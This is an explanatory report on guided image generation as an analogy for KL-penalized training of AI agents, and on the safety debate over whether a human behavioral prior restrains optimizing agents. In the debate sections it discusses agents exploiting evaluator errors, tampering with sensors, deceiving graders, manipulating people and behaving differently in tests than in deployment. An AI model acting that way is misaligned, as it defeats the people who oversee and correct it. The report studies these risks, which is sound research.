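# Guided image generation as an analogy for AI agents that optimize values under a behavioral prior, and where it breaks down

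## How guidance steers image models and how KL penalties restrain agents

Guided image generation techniques make an image generator produce what a user asks for, such as a face or a particular breed of dog, while the result still looks like an ordinary picture. The generator contains a learned model of what pictures look like in general, and guidance adds a push toward the requested content. Developers train chatbots and AI agents in a similar way. Reinforcement learning pushes the system toward outputs that score well, and a penalty on KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) keeps it close to a learned model of what people have written or done.

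Engineers can push an image generator toward "a face" and get realistic faces. Some writers on AI safety infer that an agent might be able to pursue human values just as hard, with a learned model of human behavior keeping it away from bizarre or destructive ways of satisfying them. Critics think the comparison fails at the points that matter most. It does have a mathematical basis, though, because for one choice of reward, guidance and KL-penalized training target exactly the same distribution.

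### Diffusion models and the score function

Most of the image generators discussed here are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise of a known strength to a real picture and adjusts a neural network to estimate that noise from the noisy picture. It repeats this for many pictures and for every strength of noise, from faint grain to pure static. To generate a picture, a sampler starts from static, uses the network's estimate to remove a little of the noise, and repeats until the picture is clean. Broad structure appears first and fine detail last. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, say this gradual refinement makes the process controllable, since each small step is a chance to steer the picture.

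At any given noise level, some noisy pictures are more probable than others, meaning that adding noise to real pictures would produce them more often. The score function, written ∇ log p(x), is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. For a picture with a million pixel values, it is a list of a million numbers that together give the direction in which a small change would raise the picture's log probability fastest. The denoising network already supplies this direction, because the noise it estimates is approximately the score multiplied by −σ, where σ is the strength of the noise (Ho and Salimans, 2022, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*). Subtracting the estimated noise therefore moves the picture toward more plausible ones.

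The network's learned distribution of ordinary outputs is the prior. Steering starts from it and should stay near it. The sampler needs only the slopes, not the probability of a whole picture.

### Two kinds of guidance

Suppose a user wants pictures with a label c, say "malamute". By Bayes' rule, the probability of a picture given the label is its ordinary probability, times the probability that such a picture carries the label, divided by a constant. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes the constant and leaves a sum:

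∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

The diffusion model supplies ∇ log p(x). Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, takes ∇ log p(c | x) from a separate image classifier. That classifier needs its own training on noisy pictures, because it has to work on half-finished ones. The sampler then multiplies the classifier's contribution by a number, the guidance weight ω:

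∇ log p(x) + ω ∇ log p(c | x)

This is the score of a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^ω. At ω = 0 the label has no effect, at ω = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule again, and above 1 the label gets more weight than Bayes' rule would give it. For example, suppose two pictures are equally probable under the prior, but the classifier rates one 90% likely to show a malamute and the other 30%. Under the target distribution, the first picture is three times as probable as the second at ω = 1 and 81 times as probable at ω = 4.

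Ho and Salimans had a worry about this method. Following a classifier's gradient is also how one builds an adversarial example, a picture with small changes that fool the classifier. Good marks on quality measures that themselves rely on classifiers might therefore reflect fooled classifiers more than better pictures. Their alternative, classifier-free guidance, does without the classifier. A single network learns to denoise both with and without labels, because the training program withholds the label from a random fraction of examples (typically a tenth, according to Lai and colleagues). At each sampling step the network makes one estimate with the label and one without it, and the sampler extrapolates along the difference:

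∇ log p(x) + ω [∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)]

By Bayes' rule the bracket equals ∇ log p(c | x), so with exact scores this is classifier guidance by means of a classifier implicit in the generator itself. With learned scores the equality is only approximate. Ho and Salimans note that the difference between two network outputs need not be the gradient of any classifier at all. (Readers who compare papers should know that their weight w applies to a model that already has the label, so that w equals ω − 1.)

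Raising ω makes pictures fit the label better but vary less. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) describes this as giving up variety for "more canonical" images. *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the method. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, call it the default for conditional generation. They also prove that the usual guided sampler generally does not produce the distribution p(x) · p(c | x)^ω, so the formula is best read as a target.

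### The penalty that holds a policy near its starting point

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make better-rewarded actions more probable. Its policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it outputs one at a time. An agent built on a language model also runs commands and calls tools, and receives observations in return. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations.

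Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that turned language models into chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its stages for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Developers fine-tuned a pretrained language model on examples, trained a reward model on human preferences between outputs, and then optimized the policy against the reward model's score, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is the base policy, and it supplies the behavioral prior, a prior over text or actions that comes from what people have written or done. The reward model is the evaluator, and its score is a proxy reward because it only approximates what the developers want.

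The definition of KL divergence for a policy π and a base policy π₀, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give it, is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. For each output, the logarithm records how many times more probable the new policy has made it, and the sum averages this over what the new policy actually produces. The result is zero only if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always gives an answer which the base policy gave 1% of the time has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Whether x stands for a single token or a whole trajectory makes a large difference to what a given limit allows.

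*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) justifies the penalty by what happens without it. If expected reward is the only goal, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possibility. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. Kwa and colleagues instead justify the penalty by errors in the reward model. These errors are always present but are more likely to be small near the outputs the reward model was trained on, so the penalty keeps the policy in a region where the scores are somewhat reliable. Outside that region, the policy can over-optimize, which means pushing a proxy reward so far that the result gets worse by the standard the proxy stood for.

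### The optimum under a penalty

The developer's goal is the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r(x)] is the average reward of the policy's outputs and the coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. The best policy has an exact formula. Define

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

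r(x) = β log( π\*(x) / π₀(x) ) + β log Z

Now substitute this expression for r(x) in J(π). The terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative. So J(π) is largest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. π\* is the tilted distribution, obtained by multiplying each output's prior probability by an exponential of its score and then renormalizing.

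The tilt can change probabilities sharply. Suppose a base policy answers a request with a routine reply 70% of the time, a somewhat better one 29% of the time, and a strange one 1% of the time, and the evaluator scores these replies 0, 1 and 5. At β = 1, the probabilities are multiplied by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(5) ≈ 148, which gives 0.70, 0.79 and 1.48. Dividing each product by their total of 2.97 gives the new probabilities, and the strange reply rises from 1% to about 50%.

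| Reply | Prior | Reward | Tilted, β = 2 | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 0 | 53.8% | 23.5% | 0.3% |
| Better | 29% | 1 | 36.8% | 26.5% | 1.0% |
| Strange | 1% | 5 | 9.4% | 49.9% | 98.7% |
| KL from the prior (nats) | 0 | | 0.16 | 1.67 | 4.48 |

Halving β squares every multiplier, so the strange reply's factor of 148 becomes roughly 22,000, and the policy gives this once-rare reply almost every time. The formula also finds the best compromise between reward and divergence from the base policy. At β = 1, the tilted policy has an average reward of 2.76 and a divergence penalty of 1.67, for a net of 1.09. Always giving the strange reply would net 5 − 4.61 = 0.39, and leaving the base policy unchanged would net 0.34.

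An output with a prior probability of zero stays at zero for any β, but a language model gives every token some positive probability, so a high enough score can outweigh the prior for almost any reply. The formula also treats a score of 5 the same way regardless of how the reply earned it. The strange reply could be a brilliant solution that people rarely think of, or a trick that exploits a mistake in the evaluator.

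Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. In their illustration, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimal policy is the base policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive, and KL-penalized training approximates it. This reading distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one, two mistakes that people tend to blur when they talk of "maximizing reward". Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the Bayesian account. For example, it does not explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

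### Where the two cases meet

The inoffensiveness example is classifier guidance in another medium. Let the reward be r(x) = log p(c | x), the log probability that output x deserves label c. Then exp(r(x)/β) is p(c | x) raised to the power 1/β, and the tilted distribution becomes

π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · p(c | x)^(1/β)

which is the target of guidance with weight ω = 1/β. A guidance weight of 4 corresponds to β = 0.25. Turning guidance up and making divergence cheaper are the same adjustment. (Lai and colleagues write the tilt for human preferences as exp(β · r), so their β is the inverse of the one here.)

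| Guided image generation | KL-penalized training of an agent |
|---|---|
| Image | Trajectory |
| Image prior | Behavioral prior |
| Classifier | Evaluator |
| Guidance weight ω | 1/β |

The correspondence extends from single replies to long tasks. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof with a whole trajectory in place of x. The correspondence is exact for plain text, because picking a token only adds it to the text. But if something in an agent's environment, such as a web server or a customer, responds unpredictably, training can tilt the agent's choices but not the responses, so the agent can only approach the tilted distribution over trajectories.

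Guidance and reinforcement learning also differ in mechanism in ways the table doesn't show. Guidance changes each sampling step, whereas reinforcement learning changes the network itself. In the Bayesian reading, both lead to the same kind of posterior, so this difference alone doesn't weaken the analogy. The choice of reward could matter more. A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so a picture already rated at 99% has almost nothing left to gain, while a general reward model's score may keep rising well past that of any output people have produced. Classifier-free guidance is even less like the agent's case, because its implicit classifier comes from the same network and pictures as the prior, while an agent's evaluator is usually a separate model or program with its own errors.

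### Who still uses the penalty

Textbooks such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) present the KL-penalized stage as the mathematical core of RLHF. Practice now varies more, especially for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and are often trained with rewards for answers that a program can check. DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model released in January 2025, was still trained with a token-by-token penalty, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). By December, the same company had loosened its approach. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics.

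The closest thing to a count comes from Pan (2026), *From RL Papers to Framework Code*. Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, dating from January 2025 to June 2026, and found that four had removed the KL term. The other nine did not necessarily all rely on it. TRL, a popular open-source training library, now sets the KL coefficient to zero by default.

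A penalty for diverging from a behavioral prior discourages useful novelty as well as strange exploits, because it does not distinguish between them. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model in stages. They penalized divergence from a frozen reference model in the first stage, for stability, and dropped the penalty in the second because it would needlessly restrict exploration from a strong starting point. *Learning When to Think* (2026) used no penalty at any stage. It aimed to teach a model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the starting model rarely did, and a penalty anchoring the policy to that model would have worked against this aim.

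Researchers have dropped the penalty even on tasks where no program can check the answers, although errors in a learned reward model are a greater worry there. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses language models as judges on such tasks and omits the penalty because adding it did not improve performance. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalytic materials, does use a penalty, to prevent degraded language and "exploitative outputs". In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made a common training algorithm collapse when reward arrived only at the end of a task. That last result is weaker support for the analogy, because the penalty measured divergence from a recent snapshot of the policy in training, which steadied the updates but did not tie the policy to anything people had done.

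Drift can be limited even without an explicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that adding a penalty often made little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence, and that PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, already limits how far each update moves the policy. But PPO limits each update relative to the policy just before it, so many small updates can still move the policy far from where it began.

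In a diffusion model, the prior's term stays in every denoising step, however high the user sets ω. Training with β = 0 keeps the behavioral prior only as a starting point. There is no tilted distribution, because 1/β is undefined, and the optimum is the collapse onto top-scoring outputs that Korbak and colleagues described. The starting point can also be rather artificial. Before their second stage, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on reasoning that an earlier version of it had generated. The success of guided image generators is therefore evidence, at most, about training that keeps a penalty toward a fixed base policy or stops early enough to have a similar effect. Within that scope, the analogy depends on what strong guidance does to images, what a record of behavior reveals about values, how much a KL limit permits, how consequences accumulate over a trajectory, and how an agent's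 actions alter the judgments that later score it.

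## What each side concludes from the success of image generators

The comparison between faces and values began as a reply to the older claim that human values are fragile. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a powerful AI could share all but one of the values people hold and still bring about a future that almost nobody would want. In one of his examples, an AI with every human value except a dislike of monotony might find the best possible moment and repeat it forever.

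Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that this example only shows what happens when one component of value drops to zero, whereas a system that learns from many examples makes small errors in many places. ("X-risk" means existential risk, which includes human extinction.) Human faces are also fragile by Yudkowsky's test, since a face without a nose doesn't look human, but face generators don't leave out the nose. As evidence, Grace cited a website of computer-generated faces and reproduced eight of them without cherry-picking. Almost none of the site's faces looked misshapen, although Grace did once see one made of "neon green goo". A network that has learned from many examples doesn't make the sort of mistake that people make when they work from memory. A child drawing a face may forget the nose, and a person writing down human values may forget boredom.

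Grace argued more broadly that a system doesn't have to match one exact set of values to be acceptable, because people's values differ and even one person could reach different conclusions after long reflection. Training only has to bring the system close enough. Grace thought it could end up far off if it had too few examples, or if it pretended to share its trainers' goals while having others. If developers avoid that deception, Grace thought the remaining gap could be very small, and an AI that learned a person's values as well as current systems learn faces might carry them out better than the person does.

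This argument is about learning and doesn't mention guidance or a behavioral prior. A conclusion about agents also requires explaining what happens when a system chooses actions using what it has learned, and the critics immediately focused on that step.

### The most face-like image

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI risk, answered on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Soares explained that an AI may well learn what a face is, but if someone asks it for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look very human.

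There are two ways to use a neural network to produce a picture of a face. The website Grace used runs on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes pictures from random numbers and a discriminator is trained to tell them from photographs. One participant in the online discussion of Grace's essay pointed out that giving such a generator its single most probable input produces an ordinary face. The other way is to hold a classifier or discriminator fixed and keep altering a picture to raise its "face" score. The picture soon stops resembling the classifier's training examples, and the score keeps rising even after the picture no longer shows a face. Soares's defenders said that an agent resembles this second procedure because it uses its model of value to choose among plans. Someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for the most probable one, which for a language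 model can be the same word repeated over and over.

Ege Erdil, who works on forecasting AI progress, gave a similar example from biology. Researchers train a classifier to predict some property of a protein from its structure, then hold the classifier fixed and search for the structure with the highest predicted value. Erdil said this search returns garbage. He described himself as less worried about AI than Grace, but thought this argument was a poor reason for comfort.

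The disagreement over fragility is partly about what counts as a small error. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree with Grace about errors that are small for every outcome. If the learned value of each outcome is within ε of its true value, an agent that picks the outcome with the highest learned value loses at most 2ε, because it can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best alternative by at most ε. But they expect learned values to be almost perfect in situations people understand easily and badly wrong elsewhere. Their example is an AI that tampers with its sensors so that everything looks fine.

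An average over ordinary cases can hide an error like that. An evaluator that is off by 0.01 on nearly every plan, and by 100 on one plan in a million, has an average error of about 0.0101, which would look excellent in a test. A program that samples a few ordinary plans will probably never encounter the misjudged one, but a program that searches all plans for the highest score will choose it if the error raises its score.

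Other participants objected that few people had made the claim Grace was attacking. They said an advanced AI would of course learn what people value, and the danger was that it wouldn't care. Jacob Cannell, who has written about AI designs modeled on the brain, replied that timing matters because developers need a good model of human values while the AI is still weak enough to shape, and in 2009 it was far from obvious that they could have one. In guided generation, "caring" has a fairly concrete counterpart, because the evaluator's score affects every step of the sampling, but that doesn't establish that the score is a good guide.

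### Cannell's case for diffusion planners

Cannell mainly objected that Soares had described an older kind of software. DeepDream, a Google program from 2015, did alter pictures to strengthen a classifier's response, and it produced hallucinatory images. A diffusion model with a prompt samples from the pictures that are realistic and fit the prompt, and never searches for the most face-like picture. Similarly, a good essay generator would sample from the distribution of good essays, which requires both knowledge of how people write and an ability to recognize quality.

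On this account, more computing power helps wherever developers spend it. A larger generator with more training data makes more realistic pictures, and a better evaluator makes them match the request more closely. Neither change moves the output toward a monstrous face. Cannell granted that turning the guidance weight up far enough does produce bizarre pictures, but he regarded this as misuse, much like building a capable system and then crippling it on purpose. The closest real case he could think of was early diffusion software such as Disco Diffusion, which drew people badly because it combined a weak generator with too much weight on the evaluator.

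Cannell then applied the argument to agents. A diffusion planner starts with a noisy trajectory and removes the noise step by step, while an evaluator steers the trajectory toward a goal. The generator models how events can unfold, and the evaluator identifies which possible futures fit the goal. A failure in the generator has very different results from a failure in the evaluator.

| What goes wrong | Image | Plan |
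|---|---|---|
| The generator is weak, or the push is too strong | A grotesque face | A plan that can't work |
| The evaluator is weak | A realistic corpse, when the user asked for a happy child | A workable plan for the wrong thing |

In Cannell's view, Soares's monster corresponds to a harmless failure, because an agent with an absurd plan doesn't take over anything. The dangerous case is in the bottom row, where a powerful generator produces a convincing plan and the evaluator can't tell that it is bad.

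Cannell was optimistic about that case too. Image classifiers outperformed people on some tests years before any generator could make realistic pictures, which suggested to him that recognizing a good result is easier than producing one. If the same holds for plans, good judges of plans should arrive before very capable planners. Developers can also keep retraining the evaluator as the generator improves. Cannell thought the critics kept assuming an evaluator that is never retrained, which he believed no sensible developer would use. Developers can also test the whole system inside a sealed simulation, and spend much more time generating and judging plans than carrying them out.

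The top row of the table is less reassuring than Cannell made it sound. A distorted picture does nothing, but an agent with a flawed plan may still carry out the first half of it. For example, it might delete the old copy of a database before finding out that it can't create the new one, and the data would be lost. A plan may also look unrealistic only because nothing like it appears in the training data, even though it might work well.

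### Planners that already use guidance

Small diffusion planners existed when this argument took place. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) built one called Diffuser, which treats a plan rather like a picture. Each column holds the state of a simulated robot at one moment and the action it takes then. A diffusion model learns from recorded trajectories to remove noise from the whole plan at once. A second network, used in place of the classifier in classifier guidance, learns to predict how much reward a noisy plan will earn. The robot then carries out the first action and plans again.

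Janner and colleagues wanted to solve a problem close to the one that worries Soares. When a strong search procedure plans with a learned model of the environment, it tends to exploit the model's mistakes and produce plans that resemble adversarial examples. Their method, Diffuser, makes planning part of sampling, so that a plan has to look plausible as a whole. It scored far above standard methods in maze tasks and performed about as well as they did on simulated walking and running. It could also join pieces of recorded routes into new ones.

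*Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) used classifier-free guidance for the same purpose. The model was trained on one constraint or skill at a time, but after training it could satisfy several constraints together, or combine skills, when asked to. Both results are evidence against the idea that a learned prior can only replay its data.

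A more general argument comes from Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. They connect guidance with policy improvement, the step in reinforcement learning that turns a policy into a better one. The connection runs through the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average in the same situation, if the policy then continues as usual. Averaged over the base policy's own choices, the advantage A is zero by definition. Now multiply each action's probability by f(A), where f is positive and increases with A, and renormalize. The average advantage of the new policy is

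E[f(A) · A] / E[f(A)]

with both averages taken over the base policy. Because A averages zero, the numerator is the covariance of f(A) with A, and this can't be negative when f increases with A. The new policy therefore does at least as well as the old one in every situation, and by a standard result in reinforcement learning it does at least as well overall. Guidance has this form when the label is "this was a good action", and a higher guidance weight makes f steeper.

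Frans and colleagues found in experiments on recorded data that performance generally rose with the guidance weight. Their method can also work without a separate estimate of value. When a network has learned to imitate trajectories toward a goal, classifier-free guidance with the goal as the label makes it better at reaching that goal than it would be through imitation alone.

The proof needs f to increase with the true advantage, but an evaluator only estimates that advantage. Suppose a base policy takes a common action 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. The evaluator gives the common action a 20% chance of being good and the rare action an 80% chance. If the evaluator is right, the rare action has an advantage of 9 and the common one has an advantage of −1. If it is wrong, the signs are reversed.

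| Guidance weight ω | Probability of the rare action | Average advantage if the evaluator is right | Average advantage if the evaluator is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | +2.1 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 64% | +5.4 | −5.4 |
| 4 | 97% | +8.7 | −8.7 |

Guidance toward the right objective improves the policy exactly as fast as guidance toward the wrong one damages it, with the same prior in both cases. The experiments mostly involve the right objective, because researchers choose a simulated robot's reward and don't need to ask whether reaching the end of a maze is what people really value.

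There is also some evidence that planners can do without steering. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained more than 6,000 diffusion models and found that drawing many unguided plans and keeping the highest-scoring one can work better than steering. Every candidate is an ordinary sample from the prior, and the evaluator is used only to choose among them. This fits Cannell's picture of a system that samples and doesn't maximize, at least while the number of candidates stays modest. With enough candidates, choosing the highest score will also select for the evaluator's worst mistakes.

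### The cost of staying typical

Another critic in the discussion accepted most of Cannell's description of guidance but drew the opposite conclusion. The critic agreed that guidance pushes toward faces and that the prior keeps the pictures realistic, just as a KL penalty keeps a language model's essays readable. The critic argued that the prior does this by sacrificing quality for typicality. Little quality is lost with faces because pictures of faces are common in the training data. The critic predicted that a model trained on every kind of picture except faces would make poor faces under guidance, however carefully someone adjusted it. Later experiments on generating what the training data lacked are relevant to this prediction.

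The critic thought this trade-off ruled out the approach for agents, because most good futures would look strange to people today, and a system that has to stay close to the familiar can't reach them. The critic added that the restraint applies to plans more than to outcomes, because no agent can predict outcomes perfectly. A restrained agent can't act very differently from how people have acted before, even when an unfamiliar method would lead to a result everyone recognizes as good.

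Stronger guidance makes an agent more likely to choose rare plans that its evaluator rates highly, whether or not they work. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a plan to cure a disease. The evaluator estimates that each ordinary plan has a 1% chance of success. One brilliant plan is certain to succeed, but its prior probability is one in a billion. A guidance weight of ω multiplies the probability of each ordinary plan by 0.01^ω and that of the brilliant plan by 1. At ω = 3, the agent still chooses the brilliant plan only about once in a thousand attempts. At ω = 4.5, the brilliant plan is as likely as all the ordinary plans combined, and above that the agent mostly chooses it. The same calculation applies to a one-in-a-billion plan that cures nobody but convinces the evaluator that it is certain to work.

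One participant rejected the idea that every bit of added restraint makes a system worse, which would be an extraordinary finding in machine learning. The objection seems right for small amounts of restraint. When the evaluator is unreliable, the prior blocks bad plans as well as good ones, so some restraint can improve the true result. But a restraint strong enough to block the bad plans may not leave room for a cure.

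A plan can also be unusual as a whole even if its parts are familiar. Diffuser combined familiar stretches into new routes, and most large human projects consist of tasks that engineers and clerks do every day. So an agent that stays close to human behavior at each step might still achieve something new. This weakens the objection, but also Grace's reassurance, because a harmful project can consist of routine tasks too.

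Cannell answered that the prior doesn't have to come from people. A planner can learn from its own simulated attempts in a learned model of the world, retrain on the results, and so learn to do things nobody has done. Cannell observed that people can imagine strange futures without much difficulty too. This approach removes the ceiling, but it also changes which plans the prior favors. A prior learned from human behavior favors what people would ordinarily do, while one learned from simulated attempts favors whatever would work, which might include seizing a power station. Realistic and ordinary are nearly the same thing for a picture, but a realistic plan can be far from ordinary, and Cannell's prior only keeps plans realistic. The evaluator then has to provide all the restraint that human habits would have provided.

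Grace's essay imagines AI systems that keep human habits while working to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan, forecast and study competitors, but they don't build nanotechnology to control people's minds, because that isn't part of the pattern of behavior they were designed to follow. Jenner and Treutlein accept that this could work for something like driving a car across town. But they argue that if a goal is so hard that all of humanity has so far failed to achieve it, a system that achieves it reliably has to find new and strange methods "almost tautologically". They expect many of these methods to involve acquiring resources or manipulating people, and they expect developers to keep setting harder goals. They also point out that a face generator draws samples from a distribution that already exists, while there are no examples of superhuman performance to draw from.

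### Human limits and human dangers

Erdil made a similar objection about ability. A model that only learns what people would do might run faster and more cheaply than a person, but it won't produce plans that people couldn't have thought of, and it will repeat their mistakes. Developers who want more than this can add a reward and use the model of human behavior as a restraint, as in the agents this report compares to guided image generation.

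Erdil doubted that this arrangement is safe, because a dangerous action can still be one that a human might take. His example was quantilization, which ranks the actions a base policy might take by their score, keeps a top fraction q of the policy's probability, and picks at random within it. No action can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base policy. With q set at 1%, a disaster that the base policy would cause once in a million decisions can happen at most once in 10,000. But Erdil pointed out that people might build an AI that maximizes expected utility. If the base policy would try this once in 200 decisions, a quantilizer could try it up to half the time.

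Erdil also questioned whether the prior would be what its makers think it is. A network that can model human actions can also model which actions would look human to the people checking it. If a task is hard enough, actions that only look human might be easier to produce than actions a human would really take, and training would then favor deception. Generating faces doesn't present this problem, because a picture of a face only has to look like one. Cannell replied that agents trained on human play in Minecraft, a video game, had shown no such deception, and that developers could look for it in simulation. Minecraft is weak evidence, since players seldom give an agent a reason to deceive the people who grade it.

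Some participants doubted that diffusion planning was the right model for powerful agents. One compared it with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of moves and which AlphaGo used to beat champions at the board game Go. This participant said tree search is much better at finding a narrow path with a large payoff, and is also the kind of method that exploits errors in a learned model of the world. Cannell answered that tree search doesn't scale as well as planning by a neural network. If Cannell is wrong, the most capable agents could be those least like image generators.

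### Building the restraint differently

A third view holds that a model of human behavior can make an AI safe, but that a reward with a penalty for departing from the model is the wrong way to use it. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* defends the first half of this view, arguing that a sufficiently advanced system trained only to imitate people would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or permit its extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that expected a person to do so would be making a very basic mistake. Very few people who found themselves with that control would accept human extinction.

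This argument treats the limit Erdil complains about, that an imitator can't go far beyond what people do, as a large part of why an imitator might be safe. But it applies to imitation at ω = 0, not to an agent that starts from an imitator and then follows a reward, and *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* itself says that some other types of AI deserve worry. Imitators also differ from people in ways the historical record can't settle. No person has ever existed as a million fast copies, so the historical record offers little evidence about what such a crowd would do.

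The second half of the view is about how to add a goal without losing the safety. Quantilization attempts this by limiting how much more probable any action can become, whereas the tilted distribution sets no such limit. Erdil's example shows that quantilization still depends on a base policy that hardly ever does anything disastrous. Other proposals repair the prior so that it stops giving probability to an action merely because the learner isn't sure a person would avoid it.

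### Where the sides part

Cannell and the critics both expect that searching for the image a fixed face classifier scores highest would produce a horrifying picture. They also agree that a strong planner with a weak judge is dangerous. They disagree about whether the judge can improve as fast as the planner.

Erdil put many of his objections to Ronny Fernandez, who had found Grace's argument about values the strongest part of the essay even though he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% or more. By the end of their conversation, Fernandez thought that people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly, because everything relevant is in the picture, but can't judge a plan that way. They can't even tell whether a diamond is still in a locked room if all they have is a camera image that someone could have faked. Fernandez thought Grace had shown that complexity alone isn't the obstacle,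 which leaves judging results as the difficulty. Cannell's proposal to keep retraining the evaluator works when people can label the new examples correctly, but it helps much less when the plan includes a convincing false front for the people who do the labeling. Jenner and Treutlein go further and say that it would be unsafe to optimize even a perfect prediction of which option people would prefer in every possible comparison.

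The two sides also disagree about how much failure is tolerable. A face generator that fails once in a million pictures is excellent, and its developers can use each failure to improve it. An agent that makes ten million important decisions a day at the same failure rate fails about ten times a day, and one of those failures may leave nobody able to correct it. Fernandez replied that a system with good aims and rare lapses would still be far better than the one he had feared, whose every action served a terrible goal. Erdil said he wouldn't be happy with either. The two sides differ partly over whether engineers will see the failures while they are still small. Jenner and Treutlein name this as a likely point of disagreement and think it quite likely that trial and error will stop working too soon. Cannell's sealed simulations are meant to let trial and error continue, but they help only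 if the agent behaves the same way inside them as outside.

The remaining disagreement is about how strongly AI agents will need to optimize. If a modest guidance weight on a human prior is enough for the work people want from AI, then most of what the critics fear would happen outside normal use, and Cannell is right to attribute it to a bad setting. If the work requires plans that almost no human would produce, developers will have to raise the weight, replace the prior, or drop it. Jenner and Treutlein believe that the most important goals require such plans, but admit that this belief rests on fuzzy intuitions. Nobody has measured how far a useful plan for a very hard goal lies from ordinary human behavior. The measurement is easier with pictures, because anyone can raise the guidance weight and look at the result.

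## What happens to images when guidance is turned up

Raising the guidance weight improves an image generator's pictures up to a point, then makes them worse. Colors turn garish, textures flatten, and objects lose their edges. Cannell attributed this to a bad setting, which is partly right, but theory published since 2024 traces part of the damage to the prior itself, which Cannell relied on to keep pictures realistic.

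### Why guidance misses its target

The formula for the tilted distribution describes finished pictures, but a sampler spends nearly all its time on noisy ones. To produce samples from the tilted distribution, it would have to follow, at each noise level, the score of the distribution obtained by tilting first and then adding noise. That score is not readily available. Guidance instead adds noise first and then tilts, using a classifier's predictions for noisy pictures, which gives a different result at every noise level above zero.

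In a simple example, pictures are points on a line. The class "right" contains the points 1 and 2 in equal numbers, and the class "left" contains −1 and −2. A classifier is certain about every clean point, so the distribution tilted toward "right" gives 1 and 2 half the probability each, at any positive weight ω. Once noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added, a point at position 1 has a 92% chance of coming from the right class, and one at position 2 has a 99% chance. This difference does no harm at ω = 1. At ω = 10, however, the guided score belongs to a distribution in which a noisy point is about twice as probable at 2 as at 1, and at ω = 20 the ratio is 4.6. Tilting before adding noise would have kept the two probabilities equal. The sampler therefore drifts toward 2, although a clean picture at 2 fits the label no better than one at 1.

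Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, prove that this drift happens in general for two classes that don't overlap, in one dimension and with a network that makes no errors. The tilted distribution is the same for every positive weight, but as the weight grows, the samples crowd toward the edge of the chosen class farthest from the other class, and the chance of landing away from that edge shrinks exponentially. If the classes are bell curves, which have no edge, the samples keep moving outward.

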